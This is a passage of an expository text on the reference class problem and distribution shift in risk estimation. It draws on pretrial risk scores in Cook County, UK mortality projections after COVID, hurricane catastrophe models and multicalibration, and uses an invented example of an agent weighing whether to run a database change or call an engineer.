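The formula can also show that the label shift assumption is wrong. If half of the new changes fall at peak hours, the formula gives an outage rate of 132%, which is impossible. Under label shift, the share at peak hours could not exceed 40%, even if every change caused an outage. Something other than a change in the outage rate must therefore explain the new schedule, most likely that people are booking more work at peak hours.

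### Testing which kind of shift has occurred

A change in the mix of cases is the easiest shift to detect, because the agent needs only the features of old and new jobs. It can compare the share of old and new jobs that run at peak hours. With many features, it can train a classifier to separate old jobs from new ones and test it on jobs not used in training. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the agent has found no difference, although a better classifier or more data might find one.

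Such a test can't establish that the shift is only a covariate shift. For that, the agent has to compare outcomes within each kind of case. If the outage rates for off-peak and peak-hour changes both match the old ones, the evidence favours covariate shift. If outages and successful changes each still have their old mix of hours but the overall outage rate has changed, the evidence favours label shift. If the risk at a given hour has changed in some other way, the agent needs new rates.

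Data without outcomes can't reveal concept shift on their own. Suppose the new software either leaves the off-peak risk at 2% or raises it to 5%. The company books the same jobs at the same hours in both cases, so the list of jobs is the same. A model trained on the old record would also give the same predictions, with the same confidence. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy from data without outcomes therefore have to assume something about the kind of shift.

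Collecting outcomes takes time. Suppose the company makes 100 off-peak changes under the new software and plans to raise an alarm if five or more cause outages. If the risk is still 2%, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If the risk has risen to 5%, the company has a 44% chance of missing the increase.

### Arguing that a rate carries over

Knowledge of causes can sometimes replace some of these outcomes. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of *transportability*, which sets out when a result from one population can be applied to another. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks where the two populations may differ. Rules then determine whether the old results and the observations available from the new population are enough to calculate the result for the new population.

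If the only difference is how often people book changes at peak hours, the agent can standardise by hour. If the new software affects outages directly, in unknown ways, the old record isn't enough. A more useful case lies between these. Suppose engineers know that the software affects outages only by changing how long a schema change locks a table, and that the company has logged lock times. Off-peak, 10% of old changes had long locks and an 11% risk of an outage, and the other 90% had short locks and a 1% risk, which gives the 2% average. The engineers then run changes on test copies of the new system and find that 40% have long locks. The new off-peak risk is

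0.4 × 11% + 0.6 × 1% = 5%.

The risk at a given hour has changed but the risk at a given lock time hasn't, so using lock time as the feature turns a concept shift into a covariate shift. The company has learned this without causing any customer outages. The 5% estimate depends on the claim that the software affects risk only through lock time. If the new version also contains a bug that corrupts indexes, 5% is too low.

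Pearl and Bareinboim also show that some differences need no correction. Suppose doctors want to apply the result of a medical trial in one city to another city, where people have different language skills. The difference may matter if language skill is a stand-in for age and age changes the treatment's effect. But if both cities have the same mix of ages and only teach languages differently, reweighting by language skill would introduce an error.

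### The Public Safety Assessment in Cook County

US courts have tried on a large scale to apply risk estimates from one place to cases in another. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points-based score that helps judges decide whether to release people before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures launched it in 2012, after researchers analysed nearly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. It rates the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and flags people with a high risk of committing a violent one. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, adopted it in 2015.

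Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the PSA as an example in *Against Predictive Optimization*, which argues against basing decisions about people on machine-learned predictions. They write that the base rate of violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, and that courts therefore detain too many people.

That claim goes back to a 2019 article about Cook County, The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. But the article compares people flagged for violence, not base rates. In the developer's data, 7% of people with the highest violence score were rearrested for a violent crime during their release. In Cook County, prosecutors charged about 1% of flagged people released between October 2017 and December 2018. Those rounded figures differ by a factor of about seven, and a factor of ten would require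 a Cook County rate below 0.7%.

The 1% is also based on few cases. *Does Bail Reform Increase Crime?* (Cassell and Fowles, 2020) reports only 1,038 flagged people on release, so 1% is about ten people. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8% by chance alone.

Part of the gap may come from how the court counted. Its definition of violent crime covered murder, attempted murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated battery, but left out domestic battery and simple assault. *Why Bail Reform is Safe and Effective* (Austin and Naro-Ware, 2020) reports that 0.6% of all released defendants faced a new violent charge by the court's definition, and 2.4% by a broader one. If the broader definition also quadrupled the rate for flagged people, their 1% would become 4%. The court also followed defendants for only 154 days on average. Stemen and Olson, in *Dollars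 and Sense in Cook County*, followed all released felony defendants for up to a year and found that 3% had a new case whose main charge was an offence against a person.

Judges released only 40% of flagged people, and they presumably kept in jail the ones who worried them most. Nobody knows how many of the other 60% would have committed a violent crime if released, so the 1% doesn't show that the court could have released all the flagged people at the same risk.

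The correction for label shift suggests a way to check whether the flag itself still worked. If places differ only in how common violence is, the flag should multiply the odds of violence by about the same factor everywhere. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research*, a collection of study summaries, gives figures for Harris County, Texas, and The Appeal gives figures for the other two places:

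| Place | New violent arrest or charge, flagged | Comparison group | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris County | 10.2% | 3.6% (not flagged) | 3.0 |
| Kentucky | 3% | 1% (all defendants) | about 3 |
| Cook County | 1% | 0.5% (not flagged) | about 2 |

Harris County and Kentucky have very different rates but nearly the same ratio. With a ratio of three, Cook County would have had about 16 charges among flagged people instead of ten, and chance could explain that difference. The flag may therefore have ranked people about as well in Chicago as elsewhere, even though 7% was a poor estimate of their risk. A local base rate would have removed much of that error.

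The general score for new crime had a similar problem, even though it was based on far more data. In the developer's data, 55% of people with the top score were rearrested, but in Cook County prosecutors charged only 24% of people with that score. Reweighting the national cases to match Cook County's mix of scores wouldn't have helped, because the rates differed among people with the same score. In New Jersey, the figure for the top score was 53%, close to the developer's.

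The number of people the error kept in jail is harder to estimate. More than half of the people whom the tool rated high risk stayed in jail until their cases ended, but judges also considered the charges and the lawyers' arguments. Arnold Ventures replied to The Appeal that the tool works the same way everywhere and that courts can consider local factors when they set release conditions for each score. That is a reasonable defence of how the tool ranks people, but a court can't sensibly tie detention to the top score without knowing what level of risk that score represents locally.

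An attempt to correct the court's figures ran into the same difficulty. The court had followed people released before its 2017 bail reform for 243 days on average, but those released afterwards for only 154. Cassell and Fowles projected the charges missed by the shorter follow-up and estimated that the number of released people charged with new crimes had risen by 45%. Austin and Naro-Ware objected that an earlier version of the calculation had borrowed reoffending rates from people leaving state prisons, a different population. Stemen and Olson avoided the projection by following both groups for the same length of time, over the same seasons. In each group, 17% faced a new case. More people were on release after the reform, so the number of crimes could still have risen.

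### Local checks since then

Researchers have since tested the PSA in many places, often with a measure called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUC measures only ranking, dividing everyone's estimated risk by seven would leave it unchanged, so a tool can have a high AUC in a county where its probabilities are far too high.

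Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, also looked at the rates for each score in New Mexico. They excluded people who had spent less than three days on release, because they had little opportunity to commit a new offence. About 8% of the remaining people with the lowest score for new crime were arrested or charged again, compared with about 40% of those with the highest. The 40% figure lies between Cook County's 24% and the developer's 55%. The tool predicted violent crime less accurately, and the researchers recommend telling judges more about the uncertainty of those predictions. Poor jail records limited the main analysis to 10,872 of 53,268 potential cases, from two of the six districts they had hoped to use.

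The research organisation RTI International plans to rescore the tool for individual places, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. This could improve the ranking as well as the rates, but a small county may have too few violent rearrests to do this reliably.

The law in Cook County changed in September 2023, when Illinois abolished cash bail. A judge can now jail someone before trial only if prosecutors ask for it and prove that it is necessary. The county still uses the PSA, but judges may give it little weight. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports on detention hearings that volunteers watched in a Chicago courtroom in spring 2025. About 30% of the defendants had low scores, and judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 80% of them. The network behind the study campaigned for the new law. The sample includes only people whom prosecutors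 wanted to detain, so these low scorers may not be typical.

CBS News found that 1% of the more than 40,000 defendants released in the first two years without cash bail faced a new violent charge. It contrasts this with Stemen and Olson's 3%, which is based on a much broader definition of violence. The old 1% for flagged people may also no longer hold, because the new law has changed who gets released.

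## Deciding which past years still count

The end of cash bail in Illinois left forecasters with years of records from a system that no longer exists. Epidemics, new software and warmer seas can also make a record a poor guide to the present. A forecaster who suspects this has four main options:

- *Drop the old years.* They can then do no harm, but the years that remain may be too few to fix a rate.
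- *Give them less weight.* A common scheme multiplies a year's weight by a constant λ for each year of age. If λ is 0.8, last year counts in full and the tenth year back counts 13%. By Kish's measure of effective sample size, even an endless record is then worth only (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) years, or 9.
- *Fit a trend.* This uses every year and allows for steady change, but it magnifies noise. With ten equally noisy years, a straight line's forecast for next year has about 2.2 times the standard error of a plain average.
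- *Model the disturbance.* The forecaster keeps every year in full and estimates a lasting rate and a temporary effect separately. This requires an assumption about how the effect changes over time.

### UK mortality after the pandemic

British actuaries have tried several of these since 2020. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI) publishes a model that pension schemes and insurers use to project death rates. The model smooths about 40 years of data for England and Wales to find the current rate of improvement, then blends that into a long-term rate the user chooses. Recent years therefore have a large influence. In 2020, by the CMI's figures, age-standardised death rates were around 10% above the 2015–2019 average. Treating 2020 as an ordinary year would have cut projected life expectancy by more than most users thought reasonable.

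The CMI responded by letting users choose a weight for each year. Its default weights changed from one version to the next (each version takes its name from the last year of data):

| Version | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI_2020 | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| CMI_2021 | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |
| CMI_2022 | 0% | 0% | 25% | – | – |
| CMI_2023 | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% | – |
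| CMI_2024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ignoring 2020 and 2021 was easy to defend because few people expected another such shock soon. Deciding how much 2022 should count was harder, since nobody knew whether its extra deaths were a lingering effect of the pandemic or the start of a worse trend. CMI (2023) gave 2022 a weight of 25%. Life expectancies at age 65 in the new version of the mortality model were about seven months lower for men and six months lower for women than in the previous version.

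Users expected the weights to rise to 25% for 2022 and 50% for 2023. Instead the CMI proposed 10% for both years and, after consulting users, adopted 15%. In *First look at the CMI_2023 model release*, an analysis for the consultancy Hymans Robertson, Hart (2024) called the move from 10% to 15% fairly arbitrary. It was also odd to trust recent data less just as death rates were returning to their pre-pandemic level.

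Hart found that giving 2022 and 2023 a weight of 15% produced a projection closer to the one with full weight than to the one with none, so an actuary who chose 15% to mostly ignore those years still let them strongly affect the projection. This is probably because a whole country has so many deaths that 15% of a year's data is still enough to estimate the death rate precisely, and there are no later years to pull the end of the smoothed curve away from that estimate.

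In *CMI proposes significant changes to the CMI Model*, Daneel (2025), who chairs the committee responsible for the model, cites the need for subjective judgments as a reason to abandon the weights. Hart and Gaches add in *Weight loss* that the model smoothed through the spike in deaths, so its expected figures were far from the actual ones, and many insurers adjusted the historical rates by hand before using them.

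CMI_2024, published in June 2025, gives every year full weight and adds an "overlay" for the pandemic. From 2020 onwards, roughly,

death rate in year *t* = underlying rate × (1 + *h* × ½^(*t* − 2020)),

where *h* is the size of the initial jump. Barnett Waddingham, a consultancy that helped the CMI with its analysis, puts the jump at about 12%. The overlay is then about 6% in 2021 and less than 1% by 2024. The model estimates the underlying rate and the overlay together, so data from after 2019 can change both. Some firms had instead fixed the underlying rate from pre-pandemic data and added the pandemic on top. Barnett Waddingham points out that their underlying rate could never reflect any economic, social or medical change since 2019.

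The overlay still depends on judgment, but the main choice is now how long it takes to halve, which people can compare with what happened. The CMI slightly preferred one year and thought nine months would also be reasonable. Nine months would lower life expectancy at older ages by about 0.5%. If the pandemic's effect fades faster, the underlying rate has to account for more of the deaths from 2021 to 2024.

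The overlay also has the same proportional effect at every age, which fits older people better than younger ones. Deaths at younger ages peaked in 2021, and Hart and Gaches report a particularly poor fit at ages 20 to 44. Some of the rise at those ages began before the pandemic, mainly because of accidental poisonings such as drug overdoses.

### The same overlay in other countries

The same disturbance can follow a different course in another population. The IFoA's blog post *CMI Model* (2025) describes a poor fit when the CMI applied the UK overlay to American men. The United States had about as many excess deaths in 2021 as in 2020, but the overlay had to halve between those years. The model therefore attributed the remaining deaths to the underlying rate, which appeared to rise in 2021 and then fall again. Holding the overlay level for two years before halving it fitted the data better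 and removed the implausible bump. The CMI released a test version with this flexibility in January 2026.

Other countries differ even more. Barnett Waddingham notes that Australia had no large jump in deaths until 2022, and that Dutch actuaries effectively use a half-life of about 2.4 years. Someone who borrows an overlay therefore chooses a reference class for the disturbance as well as for the death rate.

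CMI_2025, published in March 2026, kept the method and added another year of data. Life expectancy at 65 rose by about eight weeks for men and six weeks for women, which CMI (2026) attributes to low mortality in 2025, when the all-age rate was the lowest on record. The CMI considered three changes to the method and made none, but it describes these decisions as subjective and says it may revisit them.

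The default CMI_2025 model may still be too pessimistic. Honeywell and Anderson (2026), in *Predicting Post-Pandemic Mortality*, compared several views of future mortality with data up to the summer of 2026 for people aged 65 to 95. In the UK, the data looked most like a return to pre-pandemic expectations, while the default CMI_2025 was closest to a lasting change of direction. Switching to the pre-pandemic view would raise life expectancy by about 1%, but both views fit the observed data reasonably well, so six years of national death data have not settled which to use. The settings for a change of direction gave life expectancies about 3% below pre-pandemic expectations in the Netherlands but made almost no difference in the United States.

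### Near-term hurricane rates

In 2006, three American catastrophe modelling firms, AIR Worldwide, EQECAT and Risk Management Solutions (RMS), made the opposite choice and trusted recent conditions over the long record. After the hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion, the firms released "near-term" models for 2006 to 2010, which raised expected annual losses by roughly 35% to 40%. Besides those two seasons, AIR drew on forecasts of sea temperature, and RMS on the views of a panel of hurricane experts.

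Karen Clark, who developed the first hurricane model and now runs a risk management firm, compared the predictions with events in *Risk Management* (2009). The NU Online News Service (2011) reported Clark's loss figures for the full five years:

| | US landfalls, 2006–2008 | Insured losses, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | 6.4 | $60.4 billion |
| EQECAT | 6.9 | $68.2 billion |
| RMS | 7.2 | $67.2 billion |
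| Long-term average | 5.1 | about $50 billion |
| Actual | 4 | $15.2 billion |

The firms didn't publish landfall predictions. Clark derived them by applying each firm's predicted increase in losses to the long-term average of 1.7 landfalls a year, so these figures are too high if a firm expected stronger hurricanes as well as more of them. The loss estimate based on the long-term average was more than three times the actual losses, but the near-term models were further off.

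The modellers replied, in another report by the NU Online News Service, that five years is too short a period to test an estimate of average risk. EQECAT's David Smith added that the starting date matters. Losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, and the models predicted $12 billion to $13 billion. This is a good reason to be wary of short periods, but the losses of 2004 and 2005 had prompted the new models, so those losses can't also be used to test them.

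Five years is a short test. If landfalls are independent and average 1.7 a year, a five-year average has a standard error of 0.58, or 34% of the rate, nearly as large as the increase the models predicted. Clark thought it might take a couple of decades to detect a trend, and even after 20 years the standard error would be 17%. Only an extreme result could have distinguished the two rates in five years, and this one was fairly extreme. No hurricane made landfall in 2009 or 2010, so the total stayed at 4. The chance of so few is about 7% at the long-term rate and below 1% at the rate Clark derived for RMS.

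The same arithmetic counts against relying on 2004 and 2005, since two seasons are even weaker evidence of a new rate than five seasons are that a rate is wrong. In 2007, AIR stopped forecasting sea temperatures and based its model on all the years since 1900 with warm seas, and its predicted increase fell from 40% to 16%. This method selects years by a likely cause of hurricanes instead of by date. AIR acknowledged that it halves the number of years, but that still leaves about 50 instead of two.

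### Risk tools from before a reform

A legal reform can suddenly make older data outdated. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), John Logan Koepke and David Robinson warned that courts were adopting risk tools trained on data from before bail reform. Reforms often include measures that help people stay out of trouble before trial, such as text messages reminding them of court dates. A tool trained on older data would not account for these benefits, so it would produce what Koepke and Robinson called "zombie predictions", which overestimate the risk.

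New Jersey provides a partial test of whether old data overestimate risk. In January 2017 it largely replaced cash bail with decisions that draw on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score Cook County also uses. The New Jersey Courts report that, among people with the top score for new crime, 58% of those released in 2021 faced a new charge, as did 59% of those released in 2022 and 66% in 2023. In the developer's older data, 55% were rearrested, so on these figures the old data did not overestimate the risk.

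Two changes make this comparison less reliable, however, because both push the measured rates up and may hide a benefit from the reform. The pandemic delayed trials, so people spent longer on release and had more time to face a new charge. The courts closed 78% of 2017 defendants' cases by October of the following year, but only 47% of 2023 defendants' cases. New laws also erased many minor cases from the records, and the people in those cases tended to have a lower risk of rearrest. Koepke and Robinson's warning also covered missed court dates, for which the courts' report gives no rates by score.

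Colorado re-examined its pretrial tool between 2018 and 2020 and piloted a revised version, according to the National Institute of Corrections' *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study Final Report* (2020). Where a state can collect enough new outcomes, re-examining the tool is safer than guessing whether a reform has raised or lowered the risk.

### The agent's old records

In the invented database example, the new software is more like a legal reform than a pandemic, because its effect won't fade with time. An overlay that halves every year therefore wouldn't fit. Dropping everything from the old version would leave the agent with no data, and it can't estimate a trend because it has records from only one version.

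That leaves down-weighting, which contains a trap. Suppose the agent decides that the customer's 25 schema changes are out of date and should count as only 10. In the credibility formula, the weight on the customer's own 8% falls from 0.26 to 10/(10 + 72), or 0.12. The blended risk falls from 4.3% to

0.12 × 8% + 0.88 × 3% = 3.6%.

The agent now goes ahead with the change, although all it has learned is that its evidence is less reliable than it thought. It shifted weight from the customer's record to the 3% rate for all schema changes, which is just as old. The discount would make sense if the 3% came from systems already running the new version. But an average of old rates always lies between the lowest and the highest, so no choice of weights can allow for the possibility that the new version is worse than anything on record.

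A better method is to keep the old estimate and add explicit uncertainty about the new version. Log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], are convenient for this because they can take any value, so no adjustment pushes the risk below 0% or above 100%. An old estimate of 3% has log-odds of −3.48. Suppose the new version shifts them by an unknown amount, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent then considers improvement and deterioration equally likely, and gives the new risk about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1.1% and 7.8%.

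The average of the possible risks is about 4.5%, even though the doubt about the odds is symmetric, because tripling the odds would raise the risk from 3% to 8.5%, while dividing them by three would lower it only to 1%. The agent should use the average because its expected loss is 100 units times the average risk, so it calls the engineer. If it starts from the blended 4.3% instead of 3%, the same doubt gives an average of about 6%.

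The standard deviation of 1 is an assumption, and the decision can depend on it. An estimate that starts at 3% stays below the 4% threshold if the standard deviation is less than about 0.8. The company could estimate the standard deviation from how much each earlier upgrade changed the outage rate. Those upgrades would then be the reference class for this one, and there may be only a few of them.

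### When the new version is probably better

Engineers might object that the new version fixes known faults and is probably safer. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine how much such confidence is worth. If the old failure rate is *p*, and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse, the expected failure rate of the new system could be as high as

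1 − (1 − *p*)*c*.

If the old failure rate is 3% and the agent is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, the upper bound on the new failure rate is 12.7%. To get the bound below 4%, the agent would need to be about 99% sure. The bound is very cautious because it assumes that a worse version would fail every time.

A few trials can rule out that extreme. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case, given some results, over every prior that fits an assessor's partly stated beliefs. If the engineers make ten schema changes on realistic test copies without an outage, this method lowers the 12.7% to 3.4%, because a version that usually fails would hardly ever pass all ten trials. But one outage in the ten would make the bound useless, because the 90% confidence is compatible with a belief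 that the new version never fails. The outage would refute that belief and leave only the pessimistic 10%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and Salako and Muhammad caution that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing old beliefs about risk for a new version can give overoptimistic estimates once test results arrive, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old version's outage rate was equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and the new version then completes 25 changes without an outage. An agent that applied the old beliefs to the new version would estimate its outage rate at 2.1%. But if the upgrade would leave a 2% rate unchanged and cut a 20% rate to 5%, the correct estimate would be 2.9%, even though the new version is at least as good in both cases. The estimate is higher because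 25 successes almost rule out a rate of 20% but are quite common at 5%.

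## When a trained model chooses the comparison

With 20,000 changes on record, the company in the invented database example could train a model to predict outages instead of choosing reference classes by hand. The agent would enter the details of a job and get back one number. That number would still depend on a choice of class, but the choice would be harder to see.

A decision tree is the clearest example. It divides past cases by one attribute at a time. The final group that a new case falls into is its reference class, and the tree predicts that group's rate. At each step, the usual algorithm picks the split that most reduces the squared error. Among the 1,000 schema changes, splitting by hour reduces the error about 14 times as much as separating this customer from the rest, because this customer has only 25 of them. The tree therefore splits by hour first. If its settings also forbid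 groups of fewer than 50 cases, it can never single out this customer's schema changes. It gives an off-peak job a risk of 2%, and the agent goes ahead.

Logistic regression forms no explicit groups. It adds up each attribute's effect on the log-odds, and every change on record influences every prediction. A regression on the type of change and the customer gives the same job an outage risk of about 4.3%, so the agent calls the engineer. This figure depends on the assumption that being on this customer's system multiplies the odds of an outage by the same factor for schema changes as for all other changes. Here the minimum group size and the constant factor determine what the agent does, though neither looks like a choice of reference class.

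### Can deep networks escape the problem?

Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, argues that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable weights, can overcome the problem in some settings. He starts from Reichenbach's demands that a reference class be narrow and have reliable statistics, and Salmon's demand that it be homogeneous.

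These demands conflicted in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. The court needed to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, but it could have come from all smugglers caught there or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Adding attributes narrows the class and leaves fewer cases in it. A conventional model with many attributes and few cases tends to overfit, meaning it fits chance patterns in its data and predicts new cases badly.

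As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the model is just big enough to fit its training data perfectly. For many networks, the error then falls again as the model grows further, often below its earlier minimum. One likely reason is that the usual training method favours small weights, which give irrelevant features little influence. Buchholz concludes that such a network can start from the narrowest description available, keep every feature that helps and discard the rest, and so meet all three demands.

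His best example is image classification, where each image may have more pixels than the dataset has images. He accepts that training can produce an inferior solution, that slight changes to an input can cause some networks to make errors, and that in many other situations networks do no better than classical statistics.

Roth and Tolbert reject the argument. They cite experiments in which equally accurate neural networks often made different predictions about the same cases, which could hardly happen if each network had found the right class.

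Differences between kinds of prediction probably explain much of this dispute. A picture of a cat leaves little doubt about its label, and two classifiers that each label 99% of pictures correctly can disagree about at most 2% of them. But outages depend partly on things nobody recorded. A model that always predicts "no outage" is right about 99% of the company's changes, so high accuracy is no evidence that a model can tell a 2% risk from an 8% one. A perfect fit to the training data is no evidence of this either, because it gives each past change a risk of 0% or 100%, which is the useless rate of the class containing only that change.

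### Accurate models that disagree

Doctors have known about this kind of disagreement for decades. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a comparison of two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using data from 11,320 patients. The models were about equally good at ranking patients and equally well calibrated, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But their estimates differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients, and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

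Stern uses a small example to show that neither model is necessarily at fault. Suppose that three of six patients will die. A method sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom will die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom will. The nine possible ways to do this all have the same calibration and the same ability to separate the groups, but each patient is at high risk under some of them and at low risk under others.

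Such differences can change treatment. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) discusses a study of three validated scores for heart disease risk. Guidelines favoured aspirin for people at high risk but not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of the people who might have received aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

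Stern concludes that patients have no unique risk for a model to find. The example of the six patients doesn't quite establish this, because more information, such as a better blood test, might reveal who will die. It does show that calibration and overall accuracy aren't enough to choose between two existing models for one person.

### Multicalibration

A model is calibrated if about 5% of the cases it gives a 5% risk turn out to have the event, and likewise for every other figure. This is a weak test, because a model that gives every change a 1% risk would pass it if about 1% of all changes have the event.

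Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Roth and Tolbert treat these groups as reference classes and require the average prediction in each class to match the observed rate, within a small tolerance. The classes can overlap in any way, and some can depend on the model's own output, such as "schema changes with a predicted risk of 2%". The agent no longer has to choose between schema changes and changes on this customer's system, because one model can match the rates of both.

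Building such a model is simple in principle. The analyst starts with any model and looks for a group in which the average prediction is wrong, then shifts every prediction in that group by the size of the error. Each shift lowers the Brier score by

(the group's share of all cases) × (the error)².

The score can't fall below zero, so the analyst eventually runs out of groups with large errors. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles it. It grows much faster as the smallest group gets rarer.

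Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, therefore allow larger errors in smaller groups. The permitted error is proportional to one over the square root of the group's share of the data, which is about as precisely as the error can be measured. Suppose the company allows an error of 1 percentage point across its 1,000 schema changes. This customer's 25 schema changes are a fortieth of the total, so their permitted error is √40 times as large, or 6.3 points. A model that predicts 3% for them passes the test, although the observed rate is 8%. Multicalibration can include the agent's narrowest class in its list of groups, but it can't make up for having so little data on that class.

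### Reconciling two models

Two models can both be multicalibrated on the same groups and still disagree about many cases. Roth and colleagues show how to use the disagreement itself as a test. Their procedure takes two models, a margin ε for what counts as a large disagreement, and a share α of cases on which they may go on disagreeing:

1. Find the cases where the two predictions differ by more than ε. If these make up less than a share α of all cases, stop.
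2. Divide them into the cases where the first model's prediction is higher and those where the second's is.
3. In each group, compare both models' average predictions with the observed rate.
4. Take the model and group for which (the group's share) × (the error)² is largest, and shift that model's predictions in that group by the error.
5. Return to step 1.

At least one model must fail the comparison. Within each group, one model is always higher by more than ε, so their averages also differ by more than ε, and the observed rate can't be within ε/2 of both. At least one of the two groups must contain at least α/2 of all cases. Each correction therefore lowers one model's Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. (Rounding in the full procedure reduces this to αε²/16.) Neither model becomes less accurate, and the process has to end.

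The company could use this procedure on the decision tree and the logistic regression. Suppose it has 1,000 fresh schema changes with the same mix and rates as the old set. The data must be fresh because a model may have fitted chance patterns in its training data. With ε at 5 points, the models disagree about the 100 peak-hour changes, for which the tree predicts 12% and the regression about 3%. The observed rate is 12%, so the company raises the regression's predictions for those changes by 9 points. This lowers the regression's Brier score by 0.1 × 0.09², or about 0.0008, and the procedure stops.

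The regression now uses the hour, which its original formula could not do. Roth and colleagues think corrections must be able to change a model's form in this way. In their view, equally accurate models keep giving different estimates because analysts restrict them to a fixed form, such as trees of a certain depth, and a correction can't go beyond it.

But the two models still disagree about the agent's job. The tree predicts 2% and the regression 4.3%, which are less than 5 points apart but on opposite sides of the 4% threshold. If the company lowers ε to 2 points, the remaining disagreement covers only this customer's off-peak schema changes, which are at most 25 in 1,000. The procedure ignores them if α is 5%. If α is 1%, it would test them if there are at least ten, using an observed rate from at most 25 cases.

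Stricter settings need far more data. Roth and Tolbert estimate that fewer than 34,000 fresh cases are enough for agreement within 5 points on 95% of cases, if the initial Brier scores are at most 0.1. For events as rare as outages, 5 points is too coarse. By the same formula, agreement within 1 point on 99% of changes would take about 3 million cases, even with an initial Brier score of 0.01. The company has only 20,000 cases, though it might need fewer than 3 million because the formula leaves out constants and covers the worst case.

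Roth and colleagues also suggest a way for outsiders to challenge a model. Its owner keeps a set of test data and lets anyone name a group in which the predictions seem wrong. If the group is large enough and the error is real, the owner corrects the model. An engineer who suspects that large tables cause outages could name "schema changes on large tables" without building a rival model. The owner can reuse the same test data for a very large number of challenges, provided they limit how much each answer reveals about the data.

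### What agreement leaves open

Two reconciled models can agree and both be wrong about individual cases. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose half of all days at random, before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. Two forecasters who each say 50% every day would agree perfectly, but they could not tell which world they live in from past weather records, which would look the same in both. If a third forecaster did better on new days, the first two would have to revise their models.

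The guarantee also covers most cases, but doesn't ensure that any particular case is covered. Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can't tell him his true risk, but they can guarantee that few people are in his position. That makes it feasible for an institution to send these cases to a panel of experts, or to give people like Kasey the more favourable of the two predictions.

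The agent's job is like Kasey's case, since it belongs to a small group for which reasonable models give different risk estimates. Sending the job to an engineer follows the first suggestion. Following the second would be a mistake here, because the agent would act on the lower estimate and the customer would suffer if there were an outage.

All of these guarantees apply only to the population that supplied the data, which Roth and colleagues assume represents the population of interest. If both models were trained on records from the old database software and the company reconciled them using more old records, they might agree closely on a figure that is too low for the new version. Their agreement would then be no evidence that either is right about the present job.

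### When predictions carry over to a new population

Multicalibration gives some protection against one kind of shift. Let *f*(*x*) be the predicted risk for a case of kind *x*, *r*(*x*) the actual risk, and *w*(*x*) the importance weight, *p*_new(*x*)/*p*_old(*x*). If *r*(*x*) is the same in both populations, the average error in the new one is

Σ *p*_old(*x*) *w*(*x*) [*f*(*x*) − *r*(*x*)].

The model's average error in the new population equals its average error in the old population with each case weighted by *w*(*x*). If the errors cancel under those weights, the model's average prediction in the new population is correct. Multicalibration makes the errors cancel within each listed group. They therefore also cancel under any weights made by assigning each group a number and adding up the numbers for the groups each case belongs to. Computer scientists call this property universal adaptability.

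If a model predicts the correct outage rates for both off-peak and peak-hour schema changes, it will also predict the correct total for any future mix of the two, even if its trainers don't know the mix in advance.

Like importance weighting, this works only if each kind of case keeps its old risk and appears in the record, so it may fail with the new database software. The listed groups must also be detailed enough to reproduce the weights at least approximately. For example, a model that matches rates by hour may fail if the new jobs involve larger tables. Even when these conditions hold, the result applies to the average risk across the new population and doesn't establish the risk of any one job.

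### What a calibrated score means

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) points out that everyone belongs to many groups, and that calibration within some of them doesn't determine what a risk score indicates about one person. Hu therefore disputes the claim, common among people who design or defend risk scores, that a score calibrated within groups such as races "means the same thing" for members of each group.

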